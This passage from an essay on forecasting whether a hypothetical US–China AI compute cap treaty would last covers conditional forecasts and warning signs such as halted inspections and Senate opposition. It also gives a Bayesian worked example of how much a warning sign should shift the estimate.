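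According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, which make up almost all of a staged forecast.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Metaculus once asked how likely a US–China AI treaty was if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and how likely it was otherwise. The 11 forecasters answered 1 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The first condition was met and no treaty followed, so Metaculus scored the 1 percent forecast and annulled the other. The 5 percent forecast can't be tested against an outcome because its condition was never met.

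AI forecasters may therefore be most useful for running the calculation many times with different wordings and reference classes. If the answers range from 10 to 50 percent, that range is more informative than the average.

### Warning signs

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the estimate, because it is easy to explain away bad news about a deal one supports. For the AI cap, these would be the most important:

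- Thirty-four senators publicly reject its central term. The chance that the Senate approves it unchanged falls close to zero.
- Congress has not passed a law to enforce the cap by the time it takes effect. American companies may then keep training, and China will notice.
- A leading presidential candidate promises to leave the deal. The risk for January 2029 rises sharply, especially if it is an executive agreement.
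- Inspections or data exchanges stop, even for an innocent reason, as New START's inspections did in 2020.
- A dispute over compliance lasts more than a year with no correction.
- A new training method gives developers the banned capability with far less computation.

A forecast should also take good news into account. If a party corrects a small violation within weeks, as Iran did with its excess heavy water, that suggests it wants the deal to last. Successful joint tests of monitoring equipment make it more likely that the parties can carry the deal out.

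How much a warning sign should change a forecast depends on how often it also appears when a deal survives. Suppose a deal has a 10 percent risk of failing each year, and that a halt in inspections comes before half of all failures but also occurs in 10 percent of the years when the deal survives. After a halt, the risk for that year rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 percent. If inspections continue, the risk falls to about 6 percent.

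The agreement itself could make forecasting easier. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes and would not require the two countries to trust each other. If the pact's text named the signs, forecasters would not have to guess which events the two governments regarded as serious, but the governments would also know exactly which events to hide.
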